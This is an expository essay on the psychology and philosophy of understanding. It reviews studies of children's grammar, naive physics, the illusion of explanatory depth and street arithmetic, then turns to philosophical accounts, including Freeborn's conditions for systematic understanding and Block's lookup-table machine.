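By Evans's test, Berko's children had a rule for "wugs" and something more like a list for "glasses". Even when they could add the extra syllable, they did so unevenly. The plural "nizzes", the possessive "niz's" and the verb "nazzes" required almost the same sounds, but the children scored 28 per cent on the plural, 49 per cent on the possessive and 48 per cent on the verb. The plural was reliably worse than the other two.

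Michael Tomasello thinks that children's early grammar is piecemeal throughout. In 1992 he published a diary study of his daughter's speech during her second year. She seemed to have separate patterns for separate verbs, rather than a general pattern for putting the doer before the verb and the thing acted on after it. For example, she used "cut" in one simple frame but "draw", a similar sort of word, in several. Tomasello called the verbs islands. In later experiments, he and his colleagues taught two-year-olds invented verbs. The children rarely used a new verb in a pattern they had not heard it in, even when they freely used that pattern with verbs they already knew.

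Those who credit young children with a more general grammar reply that speaking is hard and that children may know more than they say. In 2006 Yael Gertner, Cynthia Fisher and Julie Eisengart showed 21-month-olds two videos side by side, one of a duck doing something to a bunny and one of the bunny doing it to the duck. When the children heard that the duck was "gorping" the bunny, they looked longer at the video in which the duck acted on the bunny. They had never heard the verb before, so they cannot have learned the word order for that verb separately. Tomasello and others answered that the children had just heard practice sentences with the same nouns, and that German children of the same age did not succeed without such practice.

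Charles Yang replied with a statistical argument about "a" and "the" rather than verbs. Most words are rare, so even a child with a general rule will say "the" before many nouns without also saying "a" before them in a recording. The numbers he calculated from a general rule matched what children say. The diary is open to a similar doubt, since a verb that a child seldom uses has few chances to appear in a second frame. This doubt does not apply to the experiments with invented verbs, where the children had plenty of chances to use a verb in a second frame and did not. Most likely, two-year-olds have some general expectations about word order that are too weak to govern what they say.

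### Adults who misread passives

Everyone expects children to have gaps. It is more surprising to find them in adults.

In a 2003 study, Fernanda Ferreira had undergraduates listen to simple sentences and name who did the action. They did well with active sentences but were wrong about a quarter of the time with passives that described something unlikely, such as "The dog was bitten by the man". Ferreira suggests that people often use a heuristic, a simple rule that works in a limited range of cases. They assume the first noun is the doer, and they favour plausible interpretations. The heuristic works for most English sentences and gives listeners an interpretation that is good enough for their purpose.

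She had earlier found something similar with Kiel Christianson and other colleagues, using sentences like "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed." Readers usually realised that the baby spat up. Many also said that Anna had dressed the baby, although the grammar requires that she was dressing herself. No single analysis of the sentence allows both answers.

Chomsky's followers usually explain errors by distinguishing competence, the grammar a speaker has, from performance, what she manages to do with it when tired, distracted or short of memory. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical, but hardly anyone can understand it on first hearing. Given a pencil and a minute, most people can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse got away. Their initial confusion therefore doesn't show that they had no rule for such sentences.

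Evidence supports this defence in Ferreira's case. Markus Bader and Michael Meng reported in 2018 that German speakers judged the plausibility of such sentences very accurately, but made errors when they had to name the doer. A listener must work out who bit whom before seeing that a sentence is implausible, so the mistakes may arise afterwards, when people search their memory of the sentence for an answer. For the sentences about Anna, Timothy Slattery and colleagues found from eye movements that readers do build the correct structure, but apparently fail to discard the wrong one they built first. Both results suggest that people use a fuller grammar than their answers alone reveal.

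Ewa Dąbrowska's results are harder to explain in this way because they differ between groups of native speakers. In 2006 she and James Street reported that less educated native speakers of English often misread implausible passives, and did worse than people who had learned English as a second language. In 2010 they had adults choose the picture that matched a sentence. The more educated adults made hardly any mistakes. The others did equally well on active sentences, but not on passives or on sentences such as "Every mug has a toothbrush in it", which they confused with the claim that every toothbrush is in a mug. Low scorers who then had a short training session on one of these two constructions improved dramatically on it, and the improvement lasted.

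Someone who thinks all native speakers have a full grammar can say that people with little schooling are less used to tests and pay less attention to odd sentences. But that would explain low scores on every kind of sentence better than it explains perfect scores on the actives. The effect of the training is compatible with both views. Dąbrowska takes it to show that these speakers had not met enough passives, which are much rarer in conversation than in print. But one short session is very little time to acquire a rule of grammar, and it may instead have taught people to use a rule they already had.

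The competence–performance distinction is a good one, but if every failure counts as performance, no evidence can count against the claim that speakers have a complete grammar. Evans's test gives one way to check the claim. If a speaker has the rule for passives, then more time, a pencil or a reason to concentrate should improve her performance on all passives together, without any lessons in the construction. If she has separate pieces of knowledge, practice should help mainly with the kinds of passive she practises. Nobody has settled which is true of Dąbrowska's participants. They nevertheless hold conversations, follow the news and argue with their families in English, and few people would take their misreading of "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that they don't understand the language.

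## Piecemeal knowledge in ordinary people

An infant cannot say how she balances, and most speakers cannot state the rules they use to form passive sentences. But people can talk about bicycles, forces and the price of fruit, and psychologists have tested whether their explanations and predictions about such things fit together. Freeborn says only that human understanding is "probably" piecemeal, and these studies are the best evidence on whether he is right about knowledge that people can put into words.

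### Zips and bicycles

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated themselves on every item. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as the names of capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence cannot explain all of it.

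*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. English encourages this confusion. Someone who cannot connect her phone to a speaker may ask "How does this work?", but she does not want to hear about radio waves. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also believe that they know whatever they could easily look up.

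A lower rating shows only that people had thought they knew more than they did. Their actual knowledge could still be a single simple picture with the details missing. Researchers have to test the knowledge itself to find out whether it comes in separate pieces.

In *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson gave people an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to draw in the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame. She counted only errors that would badly impair a real bicycle. In case people knew the answer but could not draw it, she also had them choose the right arrangement from four pictures.

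| Group | Number of people | Made an error in the drawing (per cent) | Chose a wrong picture (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44 | 40 |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60 | 55 |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9 | 13 |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16 | 12 |

The hint did not help the second group, which did worse than the first. Lawson thinks this was mainly because the second group had more women, who made about three times as many errors as men in both groups.

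The most common mistake was to run the chain around both wheels. A rider turns the front wheel to steer, so this chain would have to stretch at every corner. Someone who draws it probably knows that the handlebars turn the front wheel and that the chain helps to drive the bicycle, but has not put the two facts together. Inexperience does not fully explain the mistake, because 97 per cent of the participants who rarely or never cycled had once learned to ride.

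Lawson was testing more than memory. Somebody who understood how the parts of a bicycle work together could deduce where the chain must go. People are also bad at remembering which way the head on a coin faces, but they couldn't deduce that, because a coin works equally well either way. Memory does play some part in the bicycle results, since non-experts who could look at a real bicycle did about as well as the experts. People may not bother to remember what they can usually see.

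### A ball leaving a curved tube

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, asked college students to draw the path of a ball after it shoots out of a curved tube lying flat. Inside the tube, the wall pushes the ball sideways. Once the ball leaves, nothing does, so it continues straight in the direction it was moving. When the tube was a coil, 51 per cent of the students drew a curved path instead. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported that many of the students with such beliefs had completed at least one physics course.

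McCloskey concluded that people have a theory of motion, and that it resembles one from medieval Europe. In this theory, setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or impetus, which keeps it moving and gradually runs out. A ball that has been going around a curve would therefore keep curving for a while.

People often give different answers to problems that differ only in their details, which they should not do if they reasoned from such a theory. People correctly predict a straight path when they hear that the tube is a garden hose with water coming out. Michael Ranney asked people to draw what happens when a pendulum bob comes loose in mid-swing, and what happens when a trapeze artist lets go. Only 20 per cent gave matching answers. Even when people said that the two situations were fundamentally similar, their drawings matched only 31 per cent of the time.

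Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults were better at picking out the ball's correct path when they watched it move than when they looked at still pictures. People seem to perceive more about motion than they can use to predict it, which Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992) found somewhat paradoxical.

In *Development of intuitive theories of motion* (Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt, 1986), preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as college students on the tube problem, and school-age children did worse than both groups. The school-age children may have learned something true about objects that move in circles and then applied it where it does not hold.

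### Fragments or theories

Andrea diSessa, an education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that people have hundreds or thousands of small intuitions about motion rather than a general theory, true or false. He calls these intuitions phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. A p-prim comes from everyday experience and comes to mind as a whole in a suitable situation. People see no need to explain it further because, to them, it is just how things are.

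One p-prim is that more effort brings more result. This works well for pushing a pedal or opening a tap. The designer Donald Norman noticed that people often turn a thermostat all the way up to heat a room faster. This doesn't help, because an ordinary thermostat sets only the temperature at which the heating stops. But people would do this if they treated the thermostat like a tap. On diSessa's account, McCloskey's impetus theory is about half a dozen p-prims that happen to work together in some problems but not in others.

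Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, thinks children's ideas form theories, and she compares changes in these theories to revolutions in science. Stella Vosniadou, who has studied children's ideas about the earth and the sky, is more cautious. She accepts that children's theories are less systematic and abstract than scientific ones, and that children do not know they have them. But she thinks a few basic assumptions hold a child's ideas together. For example, a child who assumes that unsupported things fall, and then hears that the earth is round, may decide that it is round like a pancake, with people living on top. Her conclusion is false, but it reconciles what she has heard with what she already believed.

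*An Overview of Conceptual Change Theories* calls these positions knowledge-as-elements and knowledge-as-theory. Neither side thinks people answer at random. If Vosniadou is right, a child's answers should fit one idea across many situations, while diSessa's view implies that the child's way of thinking should change with the situation, even when the differences don't matter to a physicist.

### Two studies of children's idea of force

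Ioannides and Vosniadou, in *The Changing Meanings of Force* (2002), tested this prediction on 105 children aged 4 to 15 at a school in Thessaloniki. They showed each child 27 drawings of objects standing still, falling, flying through the air or being pushed, and asked whether there was a force on each object. They concluded that 88.6 per cent of the children used one of a small number of meanings of "force" consistently. Many of the youngest thought that big or heavy things have force inside them. Older children tended to think that objects acquire force when they start to move. After physics lessons, most children added gravity, or a force of pushing and pulling, to the idea of acquired force.

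diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, repeated most of the study with 30 American children and teenagers and got a very different result. Only five of them fitted one of the Greek meanings on all ten sets of questions. The researchers then set aside the preschoolers, whose answers were hard to interpret (some blamed little lobsters for the forces), and allowed each of the others two mismatches. Ten of the remaining 21 now fitted a meaning. Nine of these fitted the same one, a loose category for children who mention gravity along with other forces.

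diSessa and colleagues also added questions of their own. They asked about a ball going around in a circle on the end of a string, and then about a ball going around inside a circular tube. Nothing in the Greek meanings gives a child a reason to distinguish the two, but 12 of the 18 who answered thought that the forces were different. With two blocks leaning against each other, 13 out of 19 changed their minds about the forces depending on which block was doing the leaning. Everyone said that a block moves in the direction of a push. But when the researchers asked which way a yo-yo would roll if they gently pulled its string, all six high-school students said that it would roll away from the pull. It actually rolls towards the pull, as five of the eight preschoolers had said. The researchers think that older children have more experience of spinning things, and so expect the pull to spin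 the yo-yo rather than move it along.

The sharp disagreement between the two studies is hard to explain. diSessa and colleagues had used the words "push or pull" in half of their questions and asked for more comparisons than the Greek researchers, but reanalysing their data without these changes made almost no difference. They also looked for shared meanings that the Greek study might have missed, but the 30 participants' answers varied as much as if they had 15 to 20 separate conceptions of force between them. They admitted that they did not understand the discrepancy. They suggested that the interviewers might have worked at different speeds, since a child with more time has more chance to think of a second idea. They also suggested that the Greek word for force might matter because it also means strength, so a child who says that a big stone has more strength than a small one may not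 be stating a theory of motion.

Later research makes some of these explanations less likely. Researchers interviewed 201 students in the United States, the Philippines, Turkey, China and Mexico and scored the interviews using both studies' methods. The choice of method did not seem to explain the disagreement, and the differences between countries were too small to do so. Overall, the results were closer to those of diSessa and colleagues. *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence* (Clark et al., 2014) then compared two Turkish cities and found differences between school grades and between academic majors, but none between the cities. The interview questions and what a child thinks the interviewer wants may matter more than where the child lives. A child who believes she has to give a general rule, for example, will probably try to stick to it.

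The two sides also mean different things by "coherent". Ioannides and Vosniadou counted a child as consistent if she always explained force by weight for stationary objects and by motion for moving ones. By their figures, 59 of the 93 consistent children had a combined meaning like this. But a combined meaning is piecemeal, so their results would support the same-standard argument even if every later study had confirmed them. They would also show that the pieces can be few and stable, which diSessa denies.

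### Arithmetic in the market and on paper

Children's ideas about force are mostly wrong by the standards of physics, but Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann found similarly piecemeal knowledge in children who were very good at what they did. Their 1985 study tested five children, aged 9 to 15, who sold fruit and other goods on the streets of Recife in Brazil. The researchers posed as customers and asked what various purchases would cost and how much change they should get. The children answered 98 per cent correctly. Later the researchers gave them the same kinds of calculation in a formal test, with pencil and paper. The children solved 74 per cent of the word problems, but only 37 per cent of the sums without any context.

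One 12-year-old sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. When a customer wanted four, he started from the price of three, which he knew was 105, and added 35 to make 140. In the formal test he had to multiply 35 by 4. He said that four fives are 20 and carried the 2, but he added the 2 to the 3 before multiplying instead of after, and wrote down 200. He had two ways of answering the same question but did not use the one he was good at to check the other.

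Five children is a small sample, and they may have found the formal test intimidating. The same researchers later tested 16 Brazilian third-graders with a pretend shop, word problems and written sums. The children usually calculated in their heads for the shop and the word problems, and used school methods for the sums. They were right more often when they calculated in their heads. So the method matters at least as much as the setting, though the setting seems to influence which method children use.

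A much larger study, published in 2025 by Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues, found a similar result among 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them handled complicated transactions correctly but could not solve equally hard or easier sums in the form schools use. The researchers found that neither memorised prices nor help from other people explained the children's success in the market. A group of 471 schoolchildren with no experience of selling did better on simple abstract sums, but only 1 per cent of them could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right.

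The working children could work out totals for new combinations, so they were not just reciting prices. Each group had a method that covered many cases, but neither could readily use it on the other's problems.

### What lessons leave in place

Education often adds to such pieces instead of replacing them with something more unified. By the age of 12, most of the Greek children thought of force as something that moving objects have. Ioannides and Vosniadou found that lessons in Newtonian mechanics did not substantially change this idea. The pupils learned about gravity and kept the older idea alongside it.

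John Clement found much the same among first-year engineering students. He asked 34 of them to draw the forces on a coin after someone has thrown it upwards. Gravity is the only force, if we ignore the air, but just 12 per cent drew it alone. Of the rest, 90 per cent drew gravity pulling the coin down and a second force, from the throw, pushing it up. In two other groups who had completed a course in mechanics, only 28 and 30 per cent got it right.

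These students may never have understood the physics properly. In a 2012 study, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel examined what happens to old intuitions in people who have learned better. They had 150 undergraduates judge 200 scientific statements as quickly as possible. Some statements were true according to both science and intuition, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". Others expressed the same kind of relation but were ones on which science and intuition disagree, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". The undergraduates were slower and less accurate with the second kind in all ten subjects tested, from fractions to genetics. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that scientific knowledge suppresses earlier ideas but does not replace them.

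The delay shows that something in conflict with a person's scientific knowledge still affects how she answers, but we can't tell from it what form her earlier ideas take. She may hesitate because she sees the sun cross the sky every day, rather than because she has kept a childhood theory of astronomy. A collection of p-prims could slow her down just as well as a theory could.

Years of specialised training do not entirely remove the effect. In 2013 Deborah Kelemen and colleagues asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". The scientists accepted more of these mistaken explanations when they had to answer quickly, although they accepted fewer than undergraduates did. Shtulman and Valcarcel's undergraduates and Kelemen's scientists could usually give the right answer, so they understood the science,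 but they did not rely on it alone.

### When the pieces meet

People's knowledge is more piecemeal in some subjects than in others. diSessa and colleagues think that ideas about motion are especially fragmented because people have so much varied experience of moving things, and they allow that children's ideas about the shape of the earth may be more coherent. Ala Samarapungavan and Reinout Wiers found that about 80 per cent of the children they studied applied a single explanatory framework consistently to evolution. The illusion of understanding also varies by subject. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change* reports a survey in which more than 70 per cent of people said they could explain climate change, and more than 70 per cent said the same of healthy nutrition. When they had to pick out the accepted definition and explanation from three options each, at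 least 63 per cent succeeded for nutrition, but only 41 per cent for climate change.

Expertise makes a difference too, as Lawson's cyclists show, but people can sometimes connect what they know without years of practice. In 1982 Jim Minstrell reported that half of the high-school students he asked thought gravity was the only force on a book lying on a table. Students know that a spring pushes back when pressed, but they think of a table as merely being in the way. David Brown and Clement found that about 20 minutes of teaching could get students to see the table as slightly springy, and so as pushing up on the book, and that they still saw it that way afterwards. The lesson worked by extending an idea they already had to a case where they had not thought of using it.

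Sometimes people notice a conflict without a teacher. After finishing Lawson's test, one participant said, "I did not think long enough about the front wheel turning". But people also miss obvious conflicts. The coconut seller kept his answer of 200, and many of Ranney's participants drew different paths for two situations they had just called similar.

A critic might say that people who can connect the pieces when they stop to think had a unified understanding all along and just used it carelessly. This is not very plausible for Brown and Clement's students, who needed someone to show them that a table is like a spring. It is more plausible for the person who forgot about the front wheel, since she probably knew enough to see her mistake once she thought about the chain and the steering together.

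## Competence and understanding

People use knowledge that is tacit, piecemeal or both to catch balls, work out the price of four coconuts and follow conversations. More experiments will not settle whether this amounts to understanding, because two people can agree about everything a catcher does and still disagree about whether it counts as understanding.

Doubts about such skills go back at least to Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's 1925 translation), in which Socrates denies that cookery is a craft and calls it a knack. A cook, he says, gives people pleasure but cannot give an account of the things he uses or say what causes their effects. A doctor has studied the patient's nature and the reasons for the treatment, and can explain both. Socrates later adds that the cook works by routine and preserves only a memory of what usually happens.

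Socrates does not distinguish between two faults in the cook, who cannot explain what he does and has only a record of past results. The ball catcher cannot explain what she does either, but she has more than a record, because she catches balls thrown in ways she has never met before. A cook who could recite 500 recipes, and how diners had liked each one, could explain what he does and still have only a record. So someone who agrees with Plato about cookery could still think that the catcher understands something.

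### Grasping an explanation

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) holds that a person understands why something happens if and only if she grasps a correct explanation of it. He takes an explanation to be a set of propositions with a certain structure, such as an argument whose conclusion is the thing explained. She has to grasp both that the propositions are true and how they fit together.

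A person can know every part of an explanation and still not understand what it explains. Strevens imagines someone who knows that Newton's laws are true, and has learned from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws, but cannot see how. She does not understand why Kepler's laws hold. Understanding also requires that the explanation be correct. Creationists who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year may follow their own explanation perfectly, but they do not understand how the canyon formed.

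Strevens says that a person may grasp something without being able to put it into words, so he would not take the catcher's inability to explain as proof that she doesn't understand. But she may have no explanation to grasp. A correct explanation of why the ball lands where it does mentions gravity, the speed of the throw and air resistance, and a catcher who uses her angle of gaze to guide her running need not represent any of these.

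One of Strevens's replies to the philosopher Peter Lipton leaves her a small opening. It concerns Galileo's argument that weight makes no difference to how fast things fall. Suppose heavy things did fall faster than light ones. If a light ball were tied to a heavy one with rope, it should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy ball alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy ball, so it should also fall faster. Lipton thought that seeing this contradiction lets us understand why weight makes no difference, even though the argument is not the scientific explanation. Strevens replies that the argument relies on our intuition that a piece of rope does not affect how things fall. If that intuition is part of the correct explanation, we implicitly grasp part of that explanation; if not, we only feel as though we understand.

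By the same reasoning, a catcher whose hand closes on time because she expects falling things to speed up may implicitly grasp part of why the ball arrives when it does. That part is very small, but Strevens allows that grasping comes in degrees. He says almost nothing about what grasping is, which he calls perhaps the deepest question in philosophy. Without an answer, it is hard to say whether an expectation built into someone's timing counts as grasping.

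### Termites and bees

Daniel Dennett calls skill without understanding "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compares a termite mound in Australia with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona that looks much like it. Gaudí had plans and reasons for them, but no termite has a plan of the mound or directs the others. There are good reasons for the mound's shape, but natural selection can produce a good design without anyone having those reasons in mind.

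Machines can work the same way. Lifts once had human operators, who learned rules for running them. Engineers later built such rules into automatic lifts, which work without understanding the engineers' reasons. Dennett thinks Alan Turing similarly showed that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

Dennett holds that comprehension is made up of competences and comes in degrees, rather than being something extra that people have and termites lack. On that view, the catcher's skill may itself be a modest amount of comprehension, whereas comparing her to an automatic lift implies that her skill does not show any. A critic who uses Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" to deny that she understands anything must therefore distinguish the two more sharply than Dennett does.

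Freeborn uses an insect example for the opposite purpose, as a case of tacit understanding spread across a colony. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in a figure of eight, and the angle and duration of her dance indicate the direction and distance of the flowers. Other bees watch several dances, in effect average them, and fly to the flowers, though no single bee could do the trigonometry.

He and Dennett are describing different kinds of thing. The bees' dances are about something outside the hive and change when the location of the nectar changes, while the termites' mound is not about anything. A termite colony may also respond to its surroundings in ways that carry information about them, but the quality of the mound alone is no evidence that it does.

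### What an orrery can teach

Lipton argues for the other side in *Understanding without Explanation* (2009). He distinguishes an explanation from its benefits, which include knowing what caused something, whether it had to happen, and how it is connected with other things. If people can get these benefits in another way, they can understand without an explanation.

Seen from the Earth, Mars sometimes seems to stop and drift backwards against the stars for about ten weeks. Lipton describes someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and sees that this happens when the Earth overtakes Mars on the inside. She may then understand why Mars seems to reverse but be unable to put it into words, so she has to use the orrery to show anyone else. He also describes a scientist so expert at operating a complicated machine that she knows what causes what inside it but cannot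 say so. Lipton thinks an explanation has to be explicit, and Khalifa's *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* quotes his conclusion that "there is such a thing as tacit understanding, but not tacit explanation".

Strevens agrees that the person with the orrery understands, but says she does grasp an explanation and is merely the wrong person to communicate it. Khalifa answers with a dilemma about two people and a machine. Dan can start and stop the machine by flipping a switch, though he may have no word for "switch". Emily can do the same, and can also say in English that flipping the switch makes the machine oscillate. If explaining requires words, Emily knows everything Dan knows and also what her words refer to, so her understanding is greater. If explaining does not require words, Dan has an explanation too. A man who cannot speak could explain the machine in sign language, and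 his signs do not seem deeply different from Dan's flipping the switch to show a friend what happens.

The first half of the dilemma is less convincing than the second. Emily differs from Dan only in knowing a fact about English, and it is unclear why that should improve her understanding of the machine. Khalifa points out that we rarely believe students who say they understand more than their essays show. That may be because the essay is usually our only evidence, whereas we can watch Dan work the machine.

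All three philosophers, including two who tie understanding closely to explanation, accept that a person may understand *why* something happens without being able to say why. This is good support for the claim that understanding can be tacit. It is weaker support for the claim that the catcher understands why a ball flies as it does, because the person with the orrery has seen how the planets' motions produce the effect, while nothing in the catcher's experience shows her how the ball's speed and gravity produce its flight.

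### Mastery and ability

Linda Zagzebski connects understanding directly with skill. In *Recovering Understanding* (2001), she takes from Plato the idea that people gain understanding by learning to do something well, which makes them reliable people to consult about it. They understand how parts relate to one another and to a whole, which a map or diagram may capture better than a sentence.

Zagzebski's account suits an experienced boatbuilder better than a ball catcher. People consult the boatbuilder because he can tell or show them something useful, but several of the ball players Reed and colleagues interviewed would have given false advice about how to catch. Zagzebski also thinks that anyone who understands something understands that they do. A catcher's confidence that she understands catching may not show that she does, since Reed's students were as confident about their wrong answers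 as about their right ones.

Other philosophers treat understanding as an ability. Henk de Regt argues in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, a physicist who thinks of gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will make the molecules speed up and hit the walls harder and more often, which raises the pressure. She needs no equation for this, and she probably couldn't give rules for how she does it. Freeborn cites this kind of ability as a reason to think that some understanding is not symbolic.

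But de Regt's physicist applies her tacit skill to a theory to construct an explanation. He does not say that skill without a theory is understanding. Some philosophers think even his requirement that a person be able to construct an explanation is too strict. Strevens argues that someone may understand the tides without having the imagination or the mathematics to work them out from gravitational physics.

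Alison Hills requires more in *Understanding Why* (2016). On her account, someone who understands why *p* is true, where the reason is *q*, can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also conclude *p* from *q*, supply *q* when given *p*, and do both in similar cases. Suppose a fielder must run forward because the tangent of her angle of gaze is rising by less each second. She acts on this reason at the right moment, even for throws she has never seen, which is at least something like drawing the right conclusion. But she cannot supply the reason or explain it in her own words. So on Hills's ability account, most tacit skill falls short of understanding why.

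At the other extreme, Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, count behaviour of every kind. Understanding a friend, for instance, partly means being able to cheer him up. They describe someone's understanding of a thing by what she does with all the inputs that a judge considers relevant to it, and they warn that a very high standard may exclude some people and animals. They say this is a way to analyse understanding and does not supply criteria for it, so a coach and a physics examiner could both use it to describe the same catcher and reach opposite verdicts.

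So even if understanding is an ability, whether the catcher has it depends on which abilities count as understanding, and we can't determine that from her case.

### Freeborn's four conditions

The definition behind Freeborn's claims about people and neural networks is more precise. On his account, a system (which may be a person, a machine or a group) systematically understands a property of some target insofar as it meets four conditions:

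1. It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links connect the model with the target.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

His example is a physics student who wants to know how many nuclei will be left in a sample of barium-137m, a radioactive substance that loses half its nuclei every 2.55 minutes. Her model says that the rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei remaining:

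*dN*/*dt* = −λ*N*, which gives *N* = *N*₀*e*^(−λ*t*)

She links *N* to the number of nuclei and *t* to the time on the laboratory clock, and calculates λ (0.272 per minute) from the half-life. She can then derive that about 6.6 per cent of the nuclei will remain after ten minutes. The model treats decay as smooth, although nuclei decay one at a time and at random. It is "adequate" here only in the sense that it is good enough for her purpose.

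The links have to be in place beforehand and work automatically. Otherwise an observer could make almost any system seem to understand by interpreting its output favorably afterwards. For a catcher, the links include her eyes and the balance organs of her inner ear.

Freeborn offers two ways to test for memorisation. The first is to change features of a situation that make no difference to the property and see whether the prediction stays the same. If ω is a situation, π(ω) is the same situation after such a change, and *p̂* is the system's prediction, then a system that has not memorised should satisfy

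*p̂*(ω) ≈ *p̂*(π(ω))

The second uses the measure of compression that separates Kepler's law from a list of planets. Pure memorisation compresses nothing, so the system's storage grows in proportion to the number of examples. Suppose that LOOK-UP, the program with a table of falling distances, covers the first three seconds of a steel ball's fall in steps of a hundredth of a second. The ball falls about 44 metres, so each distance takes 13 binary digits to record to the nearest centimetre, and 300 distances take 3,900. Making the steps ten times finer makes the table ten times longer, but the formula in EQUATION stays the same length. We could add a list of corrections for air resistance to the formula, and because these are less than half a metre for a heavy ball, each would take only 6 digits instead of 13.

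The philosopher Ned Block described a far larger table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in a machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the second remark, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine would talk as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster.

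Nobody could build Block's machine. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the machine would pass the first of the two tests. If someone reworded a question, it would still give a good answer, because the programmers would have stored one for that wording too. Freeborn says that a system whose predictions survive such changes has probably compressed something. This is true of any machine people could build, but only the measure of compression rules out Block's.

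The table applies the four conditions to the cases so far.

| Case | What it might understand | Does it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball catcher | Where the ball will land | Probably not, as she can get there without a model of its flight |
| Ball catcher | When the ball will reach her hand | Probably, in a crude way, if she has a model of gravity |
| Fluent speaker | What a new sentence means | Yes, if she works it out from what she knows of the words |
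| Passive walker | Its own walking | No, because nothing in it models anything |
| Block's machine | How to continue a conversation | No, because it stores each reply separately |

The passive walker walks well but fails the first condition, so the definition does not reward every kind of competence.

Whether the speaker can state her rules has no bearing on why she does well. Of the two speakers of Gareth Evans's small language, only the one with a state for each word, rather than for each sentence, has compressed it. With 1,000 names and 1,000 predicates, that speaker would have 2,000 states and the other a million. Berko's children, who had a rule for "wugs" and little more than memory for "glasses", fall in between. Freeborn thinks that most real systems combine some memorisation with some understanding. On his definition, then, piecemeal knowledge can be understanding as long as each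 piece covers more than one case.

None of this proves that the speaker understands in the sense a sceptic means. Freeborn calls his notion of understanding deliberately thin and does not claim that it captures the word's ordinary meaning. Someone who thinks that understanding requires a grasp of reasons can accept every row of the table and say that Freeborn has defined something else. That is a fair reply, but whoever makes it still has to explain what a grasp of reasons involves without setting a standard that speakers also fail to meet.

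### What is inside and what it can do

Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding into two main families. Understanding consists in what a system has inside it on model-based accounts, and in what the system can do on ability-based ones. Accounts of either kind may also require the system to have the right history or some subjective experience. Hills's account is ability-based, and de Regt's mostly is too. Freeborn combines the two approaches by requiring a system to have a model and be able to use it.

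The sorting is meant to separate what understanding *is* from what counts as *evidence* of it. Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree that LOOK-UP did better on the test than EQUATION. Dr Benchmark thinks performance is at least part of understanding, and so prefers LOOK-UP. Dr Decode treats the scores only as evidence, and prefers EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time. More test results of the same sort would not resolve their disagreement.

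But people who favour an ability-based account need not side with Dr Benchmark, because the abilities they count can include handling new cases, which EQUATION can do and LOOK-UP can't.

This works against LOOK-UP but not against Block's machine, which has an entry for everything anyone could say within the hour. Someone who defines understanding purely by ability must either accept that the machine understands conversation for an hour or find an ability it lacks. They might say that a person, unlike the machine, could continue into a second hour. But the programmers could have stored two-hour conversations, and it would be strange if understanding the first hour depended on whether they had. Most people will conclude that how a system gets its answers matters to whether it understands.

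Having an accurate internal model is not enough for understanding either. Chen and colleagues mention a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and suggest that we might hesitate to say she understands the law. The running catcher is nearly the opposite case, since she does the right thing but may represent very little about why it works. If we are reluctant to credit the first person or Block's machine with understanding, then we probably think understanding requires both a model and the ability to use it. By that standard, the catcher's run is a poor example of understanding where balls land.

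### Understanding how, what and why

The word "understanding" may also cover too many different things. A toddler understands how to walk. A physiologist who has never been able to walk may understand walking, in that she knows how muscles, joints and balance depend on one another, and she may also understand why it works. Skill seems to guarantee only the toddler's kind of understanding. Khalifa makes the same distinction when he says that many people understand how to ride a bicycle but far fewer understand the physics.

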